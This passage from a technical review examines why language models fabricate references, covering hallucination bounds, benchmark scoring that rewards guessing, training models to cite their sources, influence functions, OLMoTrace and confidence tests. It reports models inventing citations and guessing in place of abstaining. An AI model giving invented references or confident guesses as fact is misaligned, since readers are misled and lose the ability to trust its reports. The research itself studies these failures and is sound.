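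$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\ge\;\widehat{MF}-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible falsehoods}|}-\frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\widehat{MF}$ is the number of facts that occur exactly once, divided by $n$. Miscalibration measures how far the model departs from the statistics of text. The ratio of facts to falsehoods is tiny for most arbitrary facts. The last term allows for chance variation in the sampling and is 0.007 for a million documents. The bound assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, given the training data, though Kalai and Vempala prove weaker versions that relax this assumption.

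They also show that the bound can't be made much higher in general. A model could repeat facts from its training data 80% of the time and pick an unseen statement at random the other 20%. It would be almost perfectly calibrated, and at most 20% of its statements would be false.

### What "calibrated" means in the proof

Kalai and Vempala's calibration is not the agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. To check it, we would group together all the statements that the model produces with the same probability. The model is calibrated if each group makes up the same share of its output as of real text. For every statement $y$ in a group $B$,

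$$g(y)=\frac{p(B)}{|B|}$$

where $g$ is the probability that the model produces the statement, $p(B)$ is the group's share of real text, and $|B|$ is the number of statements in it.

Suppose a model produces each of 1,000 statements with a probability of 0.0001, so that together they make up 10% of its output. If they also make up 10% of real text, the model is calibrated for this group. But 50 of the statements could account for that entire 10% of real text, and the other 950 could be false. Those 950 would then make up 9.5% of the model's output.

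A stated confidence of 80% means that a reference probably exists. In the proof, a probability measures how often a statement appears, so a real but obscure paper should have a tiny probability. A model could invent references and still have well-calibrated stated confidence if it wrote "5% confident" beside each one. A model that cited only papers it was sure of could also have well-calibrated stated confidence, but it would be badly miscalibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense. Their paper's title therefore does not mean that a model with well-calibrated stated confidence must hallucinate.

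Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship between calibration and hallucination. When they made a model less calibrated by concentrating its probability on facts it had learned well, it hallucinated less.

Miscalibration helps only if it moves probability in that direction. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that if all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, a model that produces statements from outside its training data will almost certainly produce false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. They also obtain a bound that does not weaken as the training data grows. One of Kalai and Vempala's bounds, which needs fewer assumptions than the one above, no longer implies any false statements once the training data is large enough. But Das and Srivastava's result depends heavily on the assumption about unseen statements.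 A model that could work out new facts, as in arithmetic, could go beyond its training data without error.

Kalai and Vempala concede that good prediction does not by itself require hallucination. A model that writes only the word "yay" 99% of the time and behaves like an ordinary language model the rest of the time would hallucinate in less than 1% of its documents. Its training penalty would exceed the ordinary model's by at most 4.6 per document, which is the penalty for a single token that the model had given a probability of 1%. This difference is very small for a long document. The bound therefore depends on calibration, and a model can predict text almost as well without being calibrated.

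### Writing and judging

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues extend the argument to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". They show that writing a valid response is in a sense harder than judging whether a response is valid, so whatever makes the judging difficult also causes errors in the writing.

Their judging test is a mixture of valid responses, which appear as often as in the training data, and plausible errors picked at random, with each kind making up half. The model does not answer yes or no. It counts as accepting a response if it would write that response with a probability above a threshold, which is one divided by the number of plausible errors. The result is

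$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{\max_c|V_c|}{\min_c|E_c|}-\delta$$

where err is the share of the model's own responses that are errors, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid") is the share of responses it misjudges in the test. For each question $c$, $V_c$ is the set of valid responses, including "I don't know", and $E_c$ is the set of plausible errors. A question about a birthday has two valid responses and 364 errors, so the fraction is about 0.005.

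The factor of two arises because errors make up only half of the test, so each one appears there with at most half the threshold probability. An error that the model accepts is therefore at least twice as common in the model's own writing as in the test. If the model rejects valid responses, it gives them too little probability, which leaves more for errors.

That last step works only if responses below the threshold have about the right total probability, and $\delta$ measures how far off that total is. Pretraining should keep $\delta$ small. If $\delta$ were large, multiplying every probability above the threshold by the same number would reduce the training penalty, and training tends to make such simple improvements.

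### An example with papers and authors

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a second bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\text{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}-\delta$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, and sr, the singleton rate, is the share of them that answer a question found nowhere else in the data.

Suppose the training data contains 100 million statements about who wrote which paper, and a fifth of them concern a paper that no other statement mentions. Suppose also that each paper has one author and 9,999 plausible wrong ones, and that $\delta$ is 0.01. Then

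$$\text{err}\;\ge\;0.2-0.0002-0.0146-0.01\;\approx\;0.175$$

If people ask about papers as often as those papers appear in the training data, a model with no training after pretraining will name the wrong author in at least 17.5% of its replies. With only a million statements, the term containing $N$ grows to 0.118 and the lower bound falls to about 7%.

The fifth is a share of statements, not of papers, and this affects the result. Suppose the same 100 million statements cover 10 million papers, of which 2 million appear once and the others about 12 times each. A fifth of the papers still appear only once, but the singleton rate is now 2%. The corrections add up to more than 2%, so the lower bound is negative and sets no minimum error rate.

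The example also treats each author as a random pick from 10,000 names. In practice, researchers tend to stay in one field, so a title narrows down who might have written it. If it left only ten equally likely names, the fraction would be 2/9. That is larger than the singleton rate of 0.2, so the bound would no longer guarantee any errors. Errors could still be common, because a model guessing among those ten names would be wrong nine times out of ten.

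### Why references do not fit the bound well

Kalai and Vempala doubt that many references occur only once. Researchers want people to find their work, so even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on its author's CV, an institution's website and several indexes. Kalai and Vempala conclude that invented references are not a statistical necessity. This is awkward for a theory of hallucination, because invented references are among the best-known examples.

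The peer-reviewed version of the 2025 paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), attributes invented references to poor models instead, meaning models that cannot represent the facts well, however often those facts occur. For example, an old type of language model predicted each word from only the two before it. After both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", it could use only the words "out of", so its predictions were the same for both. Whether it continued with "her mind" or "his mind", it was therefore wrong at least half the time across the two sentences, however much data it was trained on.

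Current models have a similar problem with spelling, because they read tokens rather than letters. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and correctly found one. For references, Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same training data. This is plausible, but they do not test it on references, and the idea gives no error rate.

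The bound may apply better to the link between a claim and a reference than to the reference itself. Hundreds of documents might list a paper while only one cites it for a particular finding, so a model could reproduce the reference correctly but attach it to the wrong claim. This is an inference from the theory, and such links are not entirely arbitrary, because a title often indicates roughly what a paper found.

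### Scoring rules that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to hold back doubtful answers, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give credit for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right, a guess has an expected score of 0.3 and a blank scores zero, so guessing is the better strategy whenever the model has any chance of being right.

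They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold $t$, and taking away $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. For $t=0.75$ the penalty is 3 points, and the same guess has an expected score of

$$0.3\times 1-0.7\times 3=-1.8$$

A blank still scores zero, so the model should now abstain. With an 80% chance of being right, the expected score is 0.2 and the model should answer. The two options break even at exactly 75%. (The 2025 version gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, which would put the break-even point at 67%. The published article corrects it to 3.)

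The article also tests four models on the 4,326 short factual questions of the SimpleQA benchmark. The researchers tried to reduce hallucination with a simple method: the model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The table compares accuracy with a net score that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. "Rule stated" means that the question included the scoring rule for errors and blanks.

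| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Net score, rule not stated | Net score, rule stated | Net score with check, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered accuracy for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Stating the rule raised every net score even without the check, because the models abstained more, but they still guessed too often. When the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

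Kalai and colleagues also report that the check improved results when the stated penalty was zero. In that condition, however, they replaced the check with a procedure in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. The result therefore does not show that abstaining can improve accuracy.

The experiment shows which technique a scoring rule would favour, but the researchers did not train models under different rules, so it is limited evidence that benchmarks cause hallucination. They also compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters wrong, but its accuracy is still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstains far more often. Accuracy therefore rewards the model that guesses, as the argument requires. However, OpenAI released GPT-5-mini later, so the incentive did not stop the company from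 releasing a more cautious model.

Developers can also train a model with one scoring rule while outsiders rank it on leaderboards with another. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, reply that a model trained to admit uncertainty would score worse on most of the tests people use to compare models. They accept that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, a fall that happened while most benchmarks still rewarded guessing.

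### Abstention, chat models and search

One objection to the bounds is that a model can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues agree, and describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". Such a system avoids the bound by having a large $\delta$. In a summary for OpenAI's website, they reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can decline to answer.

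Adding more examples of "I don't know" to the pretraining data would not have the same effect. A calibrated model would learn how often people decline to answer a question, not whether it has learned the answer itself. So it would sometimes abstain on facts it could state correctly and guess at ones it had never seen.

The bounds also apply only to models for which $\delta$ is small, and post-training can make it large. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. Kalai and Vempala consider this consistent with their theory, but acknowledge that their proof uses a different kind of calibration from the one these tests measure. The bounds give no minimum error rate for the references a chat model writes unless its $\delta$ is known.

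A model that can search no longer has to rely on its weights for a title. Kalai and Vempala think their analysis supports having models look facts up in a database as they write, even if the database is built only from the training data. But when a search finds nothing useful, a benchmark that gives no credit for a blank still rewards an invented answer.

### Which findings the theory explains

The theory accounts well for references that look right but have false details. The format of a reference appears millions of times in the training data, so a model can learn it as a pattern, but a PubMed number or DOI is close to arbitrary. These identifiers were often what ChatGPT got wrong in the experiments.

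The singleton bound only loosely fits the finding that models do better on familiar topics and heavily cited papers. It treats a paper mentioned twice in the training data the same as one mentioned 5,000 times. Real models seem to need far more than two mentions, which has to do with how they learn and store facts, not what the data contains.

The scoring explanation fits how models fill a list of references, as ChatGPT usually did when Moskatel and Zhang asked it for citations on migraine drugs. But papers usually cite something when they make a claim about a drug, so a model could have learned to supply a citation from pretraining alone.

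Neither of the main papers estimates what share of references occur only once in real training data, so we can't compare the bound with the rates researchers have measured. The bound also can't explain why rates of invalid references varied so widely between models in the same test, unless their training data differed enormously. Differences in size and post-training are more likely causes. Nor does it explain why invented references tend to name prolific researchers, since the proof for arbitrary facts treats all wrong answers to a question alike.

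Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for errors in summaries of a supplied paper, because a system could compare each statement with the paper and remove those that do not match. The theory therefore does not explain why models omit the limits on a study's conclusions even when they are given the text.

The bounds do not cover whether a claim came from the work cited for it. The proofs use only which facts appear in the training documents and how often, so a model could meet every condition for accuracy without retaining any information about where a fact came from.

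## Training experiments: why a model cannot name where it learned something

During ordinary pretraining, a language model learns facts without learning which document each one came from. Developers can train a model to cite its training documents only if they label the documents first, and even then the model names the wrong source much of the time.

### What pretraining keeps and loses

Suppose Tarrow and Obuya's invented paper on naps were real and part of the training data, along with a press release about it, thirty newspaper articles and a few later reviews. When the training software reaches the paper, it shifts the weights slightly. The same weights have to serve for every other document, and a single step usually averages over many pieces of text. At the end of training the weights are

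$$\theta_T=\theta_0+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t$$

where $\theta_0$ is the starting set of weights and $\Delta_t$ is the shift at step $t$. The finished model contains only the total. A total does not reveal its parts, just as a bank balance does not show which deposits produced it.

One document usually makes little difference. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, gave a finished model with 8 billion weights one extra training step on a sentence that stated a fact. On average, this raised the probability of the right answer by about half a percentage point. The effect may be larger earlier in training, before the model has learned the fact from other texts.

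The paper on naps would have its title and authors on the first page, so the training text does link the finding to its source. But a model learns to predict later tokens from earlier ones, so a title at the top mainly teaches it to predict the finding from the title. To cite the paper, the model has to predict the title from the finding. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, estimated how much individual training texts affected a model's output. The effect fell almost to zero when the key phrases in a text came in the opposite order from the prompt and output.

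The newspaper articles and reviews report the same finding as the paper. If the model later writes that naps improve recall, it may have learned this partly from each of them, in which case no single document is the source. Grosse and colleagues found that influence was typically spread over many texts.

A model can still give the correct reference for a famous paper, such as Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the double helix. It could learn the reference from textbooks even if the paper itself was missing from its training data. Knowing the reference is therefore different from having a record of learning from the paper.

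*Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) explains that the developers of Galactica, a 2022 language model for science, used the citations in scientific articles to train it to predict which paper to cite at a given point in a text. A model trained this way learns which papers scientists would cite for a sentence. That could help with a literature review, but the model may have learned the claim from a source other than the paper it predicts.

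### Farming questions for ChatGPT

*ChatGPT Hallucinates when Attributing Answers* (Zuccon, Koopman and Shaik, 2023), an early test, showed that ChatGPT's answers and sources could be badly mismatched. The researchers asked the GPT-3.5 version 160 questions from crop growers and agricultural scientists and requested evidence. An agricultural scientist judged 21 answers fully correct, 60 partly correct and 79 wrong. One answer recommended three herbicides for sowthistle, a weed that resists at least two of them.

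ChatGPT gave 450 references, of which 385 (86%) did not exist. Most of the real ones were Wikipedia pages, whose titles are easy to guess because they usually just name the subject. The researchers compared 50 of the real references with what ChatGPT had written about them. Five fully supported the claims, six did so partly and 39 not at all. (By their own count 65 references were real, and they do not explain the difference.)

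One of the five was a journal article on how phosphorus affects carbon in soil. ChatGPT cited it, but its answer used none of the article's very good evidence on the question, did not discuss phosphorus and was wrong.

Zuccon and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may draw on good information but be unable to identify its source. Their results fit this idea but can't confirm it, because nobody outside OpenAI knew which farming documents the model was trained on. If the relevant papers were missing from the training data, the model could not have cited them as its sources, however well it recalled that data.

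### A hundred thousand labelled documents

Khalifa and colleagues avoided this problem by generating the training documents themselves with a program. It produced 100,000 short texts, each with about four sentences on two to four fictitious people. A typical sentence is "Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams." Each fact occurred in only one document, so every question had exactly one correct source.

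Each document had an identifier made from the first three letters of each surname in it, in random order. The identifier for the document about people called Austin, Brown, Johnston and Goodwin was "bro-goo-aus-joh".

The researchers continued pretraining TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on these documents. They compared four versions of the documents, with the identifier left out, placed once at the start, placed once at the end, or repeated after every sentence. They then trained each model to answer questions about half of the documents and, if its documents had identifiers, to name the source. The test questions were about the other half, so the models given identifiers had been trained on the test documents and their identifiers but not on citing them.

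With ordinary training, which used no identifiers, the model answered 80.9% of the test questions correctly. With the identifier after every sentence, it answered 88.8% correctly, and the right document was its first choice of source for 47.3% of those correct answers. For 1,000 questions, this works out as follows:

| Result | Ordinary training | Identifier after every sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, right source | 0 | 420 |
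| Right answer, wrong source | 0 | 468 |
| Right answer, no source | 809 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | 191 | 112 |

The ordinary model could not cite its sources because the experiment never showed it an identifier. The researchers did not ask it for one, so they did not measure this failure. The model still answered four questions in five, so learning a fact did not require a label for its source.

The identifiers in the right-hand column all belong to real documents, because the software let the model choose only among existing identifiers. The 468 wrong citations are therefore unsupported, not fabricated. Without this restriction, the model might also have invented identifiers by combining plausible syllables, much as ChatGPT made up DOIs.

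Forty-seven per cent is far better than guessing. The name in the question reveals part of the identifier, but the data contain 557 surnames, each occurring in roughly 540 documents. Khalifa and colleagues also compared the model's ten most likely sources for questions about different people with the same surname. The lists hardly overlapped, so the model was using more than the name.

### Why the position of the label matters

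Putting the identifier only at the start or only at the end of a document worked poorly. When it was at the end, the model learned to produce it after reading the whole document, but each test question was about a single fact. Repeating the identifier after every sentence linked it to each fact separately.

The researchers also got reasonable results with a single identifier at the end of each document by training the model to answer the question, recite the rest of the document and only then name the source. This presumably worked because the recital recreated the conditions in which the model had first seen the identifier.

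In another comparison, copying facts into other documents led to more correct answers but no better citations. Citations improved only when the model saw the same document several times with its sentences in a different order.

Repeating the identifiers also increased the amount of training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. The model had more difficulty citing documents that contained more facts. Training software often joins several documents into one sequence to save computing time. In early tests, this led the model to associate an identifier with facts from the wrong document, so the researchers had to stop it from using neighbouring documents as context.

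Khalifa and colleagues suggest that training with identifiers improves answers by tying the model more closely to its training data, but one of their results counts against this. When they replaced the surname identifiers with random eight-digit numbers, correct answers rose to 95.9%, but the model ranked the right source first for only 39.8% of them. If a closer link to the source had improved the answers, the model should also have become better at identifying the source.

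### The same idea with real papers

Real documents are longer than four sentences, and they repeat and paraphrase one another. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with Wikipedia articles, web pages and 22,743 papers from arXiv, using titles as identifiers. It also included fictional documents written after the models' original training, so the models could not have already known their contents.

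Active Indexing is a method in which another language model writes extra training text about each document. Some of this text consists of questions about the contents of a document identified by its title, which teach the model being trained to recall facts from a given source. To teach it to recall the source of a given fact, the rest consists of questions that draw on several related documents, with answers that cite them.

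The table shows how Qwen-2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, performed on questions about the arXiv papers. All four versions had some training in answering with citations.

| Further pretraining | Answer score (out of 100) | Citations naming the right paper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9 | 0.6% |
| Title after each passage | 65.7 | 2.4% |
| Title after each fact | 62.4 | 2.5% |
| Active Indexing | 66.6 | 32.6% |

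Repeating the title after each fact had worked on the synthetic biographies but barely helped here. Active Indexing raised the share of correct citations from 0.6% to 32.6%, while the answer score rose by less than one point, so the model could answer about as well whether or not it could name a source.

Memorising titles was not enough for a model to name the source of its answers either. In a test on the fictional documents, Huang and colleagues had a model read the labelled text many more times. It then named the right title 75% of the time when shown a whole document, up from 27%, but only 6% of the time when given just a question and its own answer, slightly less often than before. With Active Indexing, the corresponding figures were 95% and 54%.

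The model had learned to do more than guess which title suits a question. For the fictional documents, the correct title ranked on average only 208th out of 6,822 in similarity to the question and answer. Even among the documents whose titles gave the least help, 40% of citations were correct.

GPT-4.1, a much larger model from OpenAI, scored 93.0 for its answers about the arXiv papers and zero for its citations. Both scores need some caution. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, including its own. The researchers restricted the smaller models' citations to titles in their collection, but could not do this with GPT-4.1. They also counted only the paper behind each question as correct, so a different paper with the same finding would have counted as wrong.

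On questions about Wikipedia, 23% of GPT-4.1's citations were correct, as were 20% of Qwen's without further pretraining. Many Wikipedia titles name the person or thing in the answer, and models also memorise these titles from ordinary training text, so, as in the farming test, a correct reference is weak evidence that a model can trace what it has learned to its source.

Huang and colleagues argue that Active Indexing aligns citations with the model's real training history. This is fair for the fictional documents, since the model could hardly have learned the details of an invented event anywhere else. The argument is less convincing for the arXiv papers, because Qwen scored 65.9 on those questions before it was trained on any of the labelled copies, so it probably knew much of the material already. The later training attached a title to that knowledge, and Qwen may have learned the answer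 from a different source than the paper it cites, even if that paper supports the answer.

The method would also take a lot of compute for a large model. The researchers generated 2.75 billion tokens of extra text for 390 million tokens of documents, about seven times the original. At that ratio, a model trained on a trillion tokens would need another seven trillion. Khalifa and colleagues propose labelling only sources worth citing, which for literature reviews might mean only scientific papers.

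### Estimating which documents mattered

Researchers can instead leave the model unchanged and trace its output to the training data themselves. The most direct test would be to remove a document from the training data, retrain the model and see whether its answer changes. This is far too expensive for a large model, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions.

An influence function estimates how the penalty on an answer $q$ would change if the training data included one more copy of a document $d$. Up to a constant factor,

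$$\text{change in penalty}\;\approx\;-\nabla L(q)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(d)$$

The gradient $\nabla L(d)$ shows how the penalty on the document would change if each weight moved slightly, and $\nabla L(q)$ does the same for the answer. The matrix $H$ describes how these gradients change as the weights move. Multiplying $\nabla L(d)$ by $-H^{-1}$ estimates how the extra document would shift the weights. Multiplying that shift by $\nabla L(q)$ estimates the change in the answer's penalty, which is negative if the document makes the answer more probable.

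The calculation needs the model's weights and its training documents, so outsiders can't do it for a model whose developer keeps these private. Each gradient also contains as many numbers as the model has weights. Chang and colleagues compressed the gradients for 365 million passages to about 65,000 numbers each, and the result still took up 87 terabytes.

They then compared TrackStar, their own gradient-based method for finding the passages behind a fact, with an ordinary keyword search, which does not use the model.

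| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Rise in the answer's probability after one more training step |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact, while TrackStar found passages that had more effect on the model. Worledge and colleagues call these corroborative and contributive attribution, and here the two often led to different documents. For example, the model correctly stated that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but TrackStar's top-ranked passage was about a political scientist in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. The model may have guessed the city from the name.

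TrackStar's advantage in the last column is partly due to the test's design, because TrackStar uses gradients to predict the effect of a small training step, and the test measures the effect of such a step. The test also measures how further training on a passage changes a finished model, which may differ from the passage's effect during the original training. The model was weak by current standards and completed only about a third of the factual prompts correctly. With larger models and longer training, the influential passages more often stated the fact, so the gap may be smaller in today's models.

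Among 1,592 model answers counted as wrong, TrackStar found a passage supporting the answer for 28.5%, though many of these answers turned out to be acceptable. More often, the passages that influenced the answer matched only a name or some other part of the statement. This suggests that the model was guessing from partial information, which is also a plausible explanation for many invented references.

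Researchers disagree about how far to trust estimates from influence functions. Grosse and colleagues, who applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights, acknowledge that for neural networks the results match retraining poorly. They interpret the results as estimates of a more limited change close to the trained weights. They could also search only a fraction of the training data and did not cover post-training. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that the method performed poorly in most of their tests. One of their explanations is that a change in the weights need not produce a corresponding change in what the model writes, a problem that a better approximation would not solve.

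### Matching the words

OLMoTrace, a public tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the training data for the model's exact words and does not use gradients (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025). For each position in an answer, it finds the longest run of tokens starting there that also occurs in the training data, and it discards any run that lies inside a longer one. It keeps the runs with the least common words, about 23 for an answer of 450 tokens, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It ranks these documents by how many words they share with the question and answer.

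The search takes about four and a half seconds because the developers sort the training text in advance, so the software can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. For the largest model the tool covers, they sorted 4.6 trillion tokens from 3.2 billion documents. The developers can do this because they publish the training data of their OLMo models. Other companies could use the tool on their own models, but outsiders would need the training data.

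A match shows that the words were in the training data, but Liu and colleagues warn that it does not show that the document caused the output or supports it. In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the tool returned ten documents with the same words. The model could have learned the fact from any of them, or from other documents that worded it differently. In another example, the model correctly worked out that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, and the tool found the same line of working in the training data. The model might have copied the line, but anyone who does the calculation correctly in standard notation will write much the same thing.

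A missing match proves little either, since a model can learn a fact from one sentence and express it in another. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that after someone renames the variables in a program, OLMoTrace can match only short fragments that many programs share, and the true source often no longer ranks first. Literature reviews paraphrase nearly everything, so exact matching probably misses many of their sources too.

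OLMoTrace may work better on references than on claims, because a title has only one correct wording. If a model invents a paper, searching its full training data could show whether the false title was already there or the model put it together. None of the three case studies in the OLMoTrace paper involves a reference, but the test would be fairly easy to run on an open model like OLMo.

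## Calibration tests: whether a model's confidence tracks the truth of its references

A model that can't name the source of a claim might still respond differently to a title it saw many times in training than to one it has just made up. If so, its confidence could show readers which references to check first. Researchers test this by asking a model about its own references, or by repeating a request to see whether the same references come back.

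### Calibration error and AUC

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence is from accuracy. Researchers sort the references into bins by confidence, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its references that exist:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $M$ is the number of bins, usually ten, $N$ is the number of references, and $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$. The accuracy $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of references in the bin that exist, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is the model's average confidence across all references in the bin. An ECE of 0.1 means that confidence differs from accuracy by an average of 10 percentage points.

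The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). For every cut-off score, the curve plots the share of real references that score above it against the share of fabricated ones that do. The AUC is the chance that a randomly picked real reference scores higher than a randomly picked fabricated one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

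Suppose a model lists ten references, six real and four fabricated, and we compare three sets of scores:

| Confidence in the six real references | Confidence in the four fabricated ones | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94%, 95%, 96%, 97%, 98%, 99% | 90%, 91%, 92%, 93% | 0.345 | 1 |
| 60% each | 60% each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 95% each | 5% each | 0.05 | 1 |

In the first row, all ten scores fall in the top bin. Their average is 94.5%, but only 60% of the references exist, so the ECE is 0.345. Every real reference still scores higher than every invented one, so a reader who threw out everything below 94% would keep only the six real references. But to find that cut-off, someone has to check a sample of references first.

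An adjustment that keeps the scores in the same order can improve calibration but leaves the AUC unchanged, so poor calibration is often easier to repair than poor discrimination. The ECE also depends on how predictions are binned. Some researchers put an equal number of predictions in each bin, which here would put one reference in each bin and give an ECE of 0.387 for the first row. A small difference in ECE between two papers may therefore be due only to their choice of bins.

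### Asking a model about its own references

In 2023, Agrawal and colleagues proposed studying invented references as a test case for hallucination in general. They picked 200 computer science topics at random from a standard classification and asked six models for five existing titles on each, which gave 1,000 titles per model. They counted a title as hallucinated if a Bing search for the exact phrase found nothing. By this test, GPT-4 hallucinated 46.8% of its titles, ChatGPT 59.6%, and the other four models between 66% and 77%.

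The researchers then questioned each model about the titles it had generated, without giving it a search engine. In the direct queries, they asked whether the paper existed, using three wordings, one of which also showed the model other references for comparison. The model answered each query ten times, and the score was the share of answers containing "yes".

In an indirect query, the model is asked who wrote the paper. The model answered in three separate sessions, then estimated how much each pair of author lists overlapped. The average overlap was the score. The idea comes from advice that detectives should interview witnesses separately and ask open questions, because witnesses can agree on a "yes" more easily than on details. In the study's illustration, a model answers twice that "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" exists, but lists three authors in one session and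 two different ones in another.

For GPT-4, the simplest direct query had an AUC of 0.887 and the indirect query 0.878, so either would score a real title above a hallucinated one about 88% of the time. Indirect queries worked better than direct ones for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. Neither worked well for the two smaller Llama 2 models or for GPT-3. Combining direct and indirect queries gave the best results for every model.

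The paper's appendix lists the indirect scores of 60 GPT-4 titles, half of them real, which gives an idea of how useful such an AUC is. A cut-off of 0.3 would keep 25 of the 30 real titles and three of the 30 hallucinated ones. If the same proportions held for all 1,000 titles, the share of hallucinated titles would fall from 47% to about 10%, but a sixth of the real ones would be lost. The true result would probably be a little worse, because this cut-off was chosen after seeing the scores.

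The indirect query fails when a model names the same plausible authors for a false title every time. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and in all three sessions attributed it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. For an invented title on exploratory data analysis, it named John Tukey, who wrote the classic book on the subject, in two of the three sessions.

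The opposite error, which may still be common, occurs when a paper is real but the model can't recall who wrote it. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it without a web search. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a real paper with a working identifier, it listed the authors correctly only 28.7% of the time. Across all the models, most of the faulty lists had the right first author followed by invented co-authors. If the invented names changed from one session to the next, an indirect query would give many real papers low scores.

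Agrawal and colleagues do not claim that their scores are calibrated, so an overlap of 70% does not mean a 70% chance that the paper exists. They argue that if a model can detect its own false references, it already has much of the information it needs to avoid them, and changing how it generates text might be enough. They concede that searching a publication index would be more accurate if the only goal were to catch false references. Their experiment cost about $412, and they call the method "impractically expensive".

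### When the same reference comes back

Naser's test of ten models used a simpler signal: whether a reference recurred when a model received the same request three times. The software confirmed 28.6% of the references that a model gave in only one of the three runs and 88.9% of those that recurred. Agreement between models was a similar signal. The software confirmed 16.5% of the titles that only one model gave, 87.4% of those that two gave, and 95.6% of those that three or more gave, so most of the gain came from the second model. (Elsewhere the paper gives 91.8% for exactly three models.)

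A likely explanation is that a false reference can take many forms, so two runs seldom produce the same one. The biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues supports this. In 50 of the 69 passages, they removed a reference they had earlier identified as fabricated. The models often fabricated a replacement, but it rarely resembled the old reference, and the identifiers matched in only 0.1% of cases.

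Repetition probably separates real papers from invented ones less well than Naser's figures indicate. The strict threshold left many references to real papers unconfirmed because their titles were slightly wrong. If a model garbled a title differently in each run, the same real paper would count as three unconfirmed references that never recurred. References the models copied from a supplied list would also tend to recur, and Naser does not say whether the comparison excluded them.

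Related models are also likely to agree more often, whether or not they are right. Of all the different titles from GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, 54% came from both models, while most pairs of models shared between 15% and 25%. Shared training or copying from the same lists could explain this. Agreement between two models from different developers would be stronger evidence that a paper exists.

A reader who kept only recurring references would also lose some real ones, since more than a quarter of the references that appeared only once were confirmed. Little-known papers would probably be lost most often, and a literature review may need them more than famous ones.

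These signals may also depend partly on how ordinary a reference looks. Naser trained a classifier on only the text of each reference, without consulting a model or a database. Its AUC was 0.876, almost the same as for GPT-4's answers about its own titles. Unconfirmed references listed fewer authors on average (1.81 compared with 2.07) and were less likely to include "et al." (5% compared with 22%). The two experiments used different references, so their AUCs are not directly comparable. The classifier may also have learned part of the scoring rule, which gave points for authors and years. Still, a high AUC does not by itself show that a model is using anything it learned about the paper.

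### Confidence in ordinary answers

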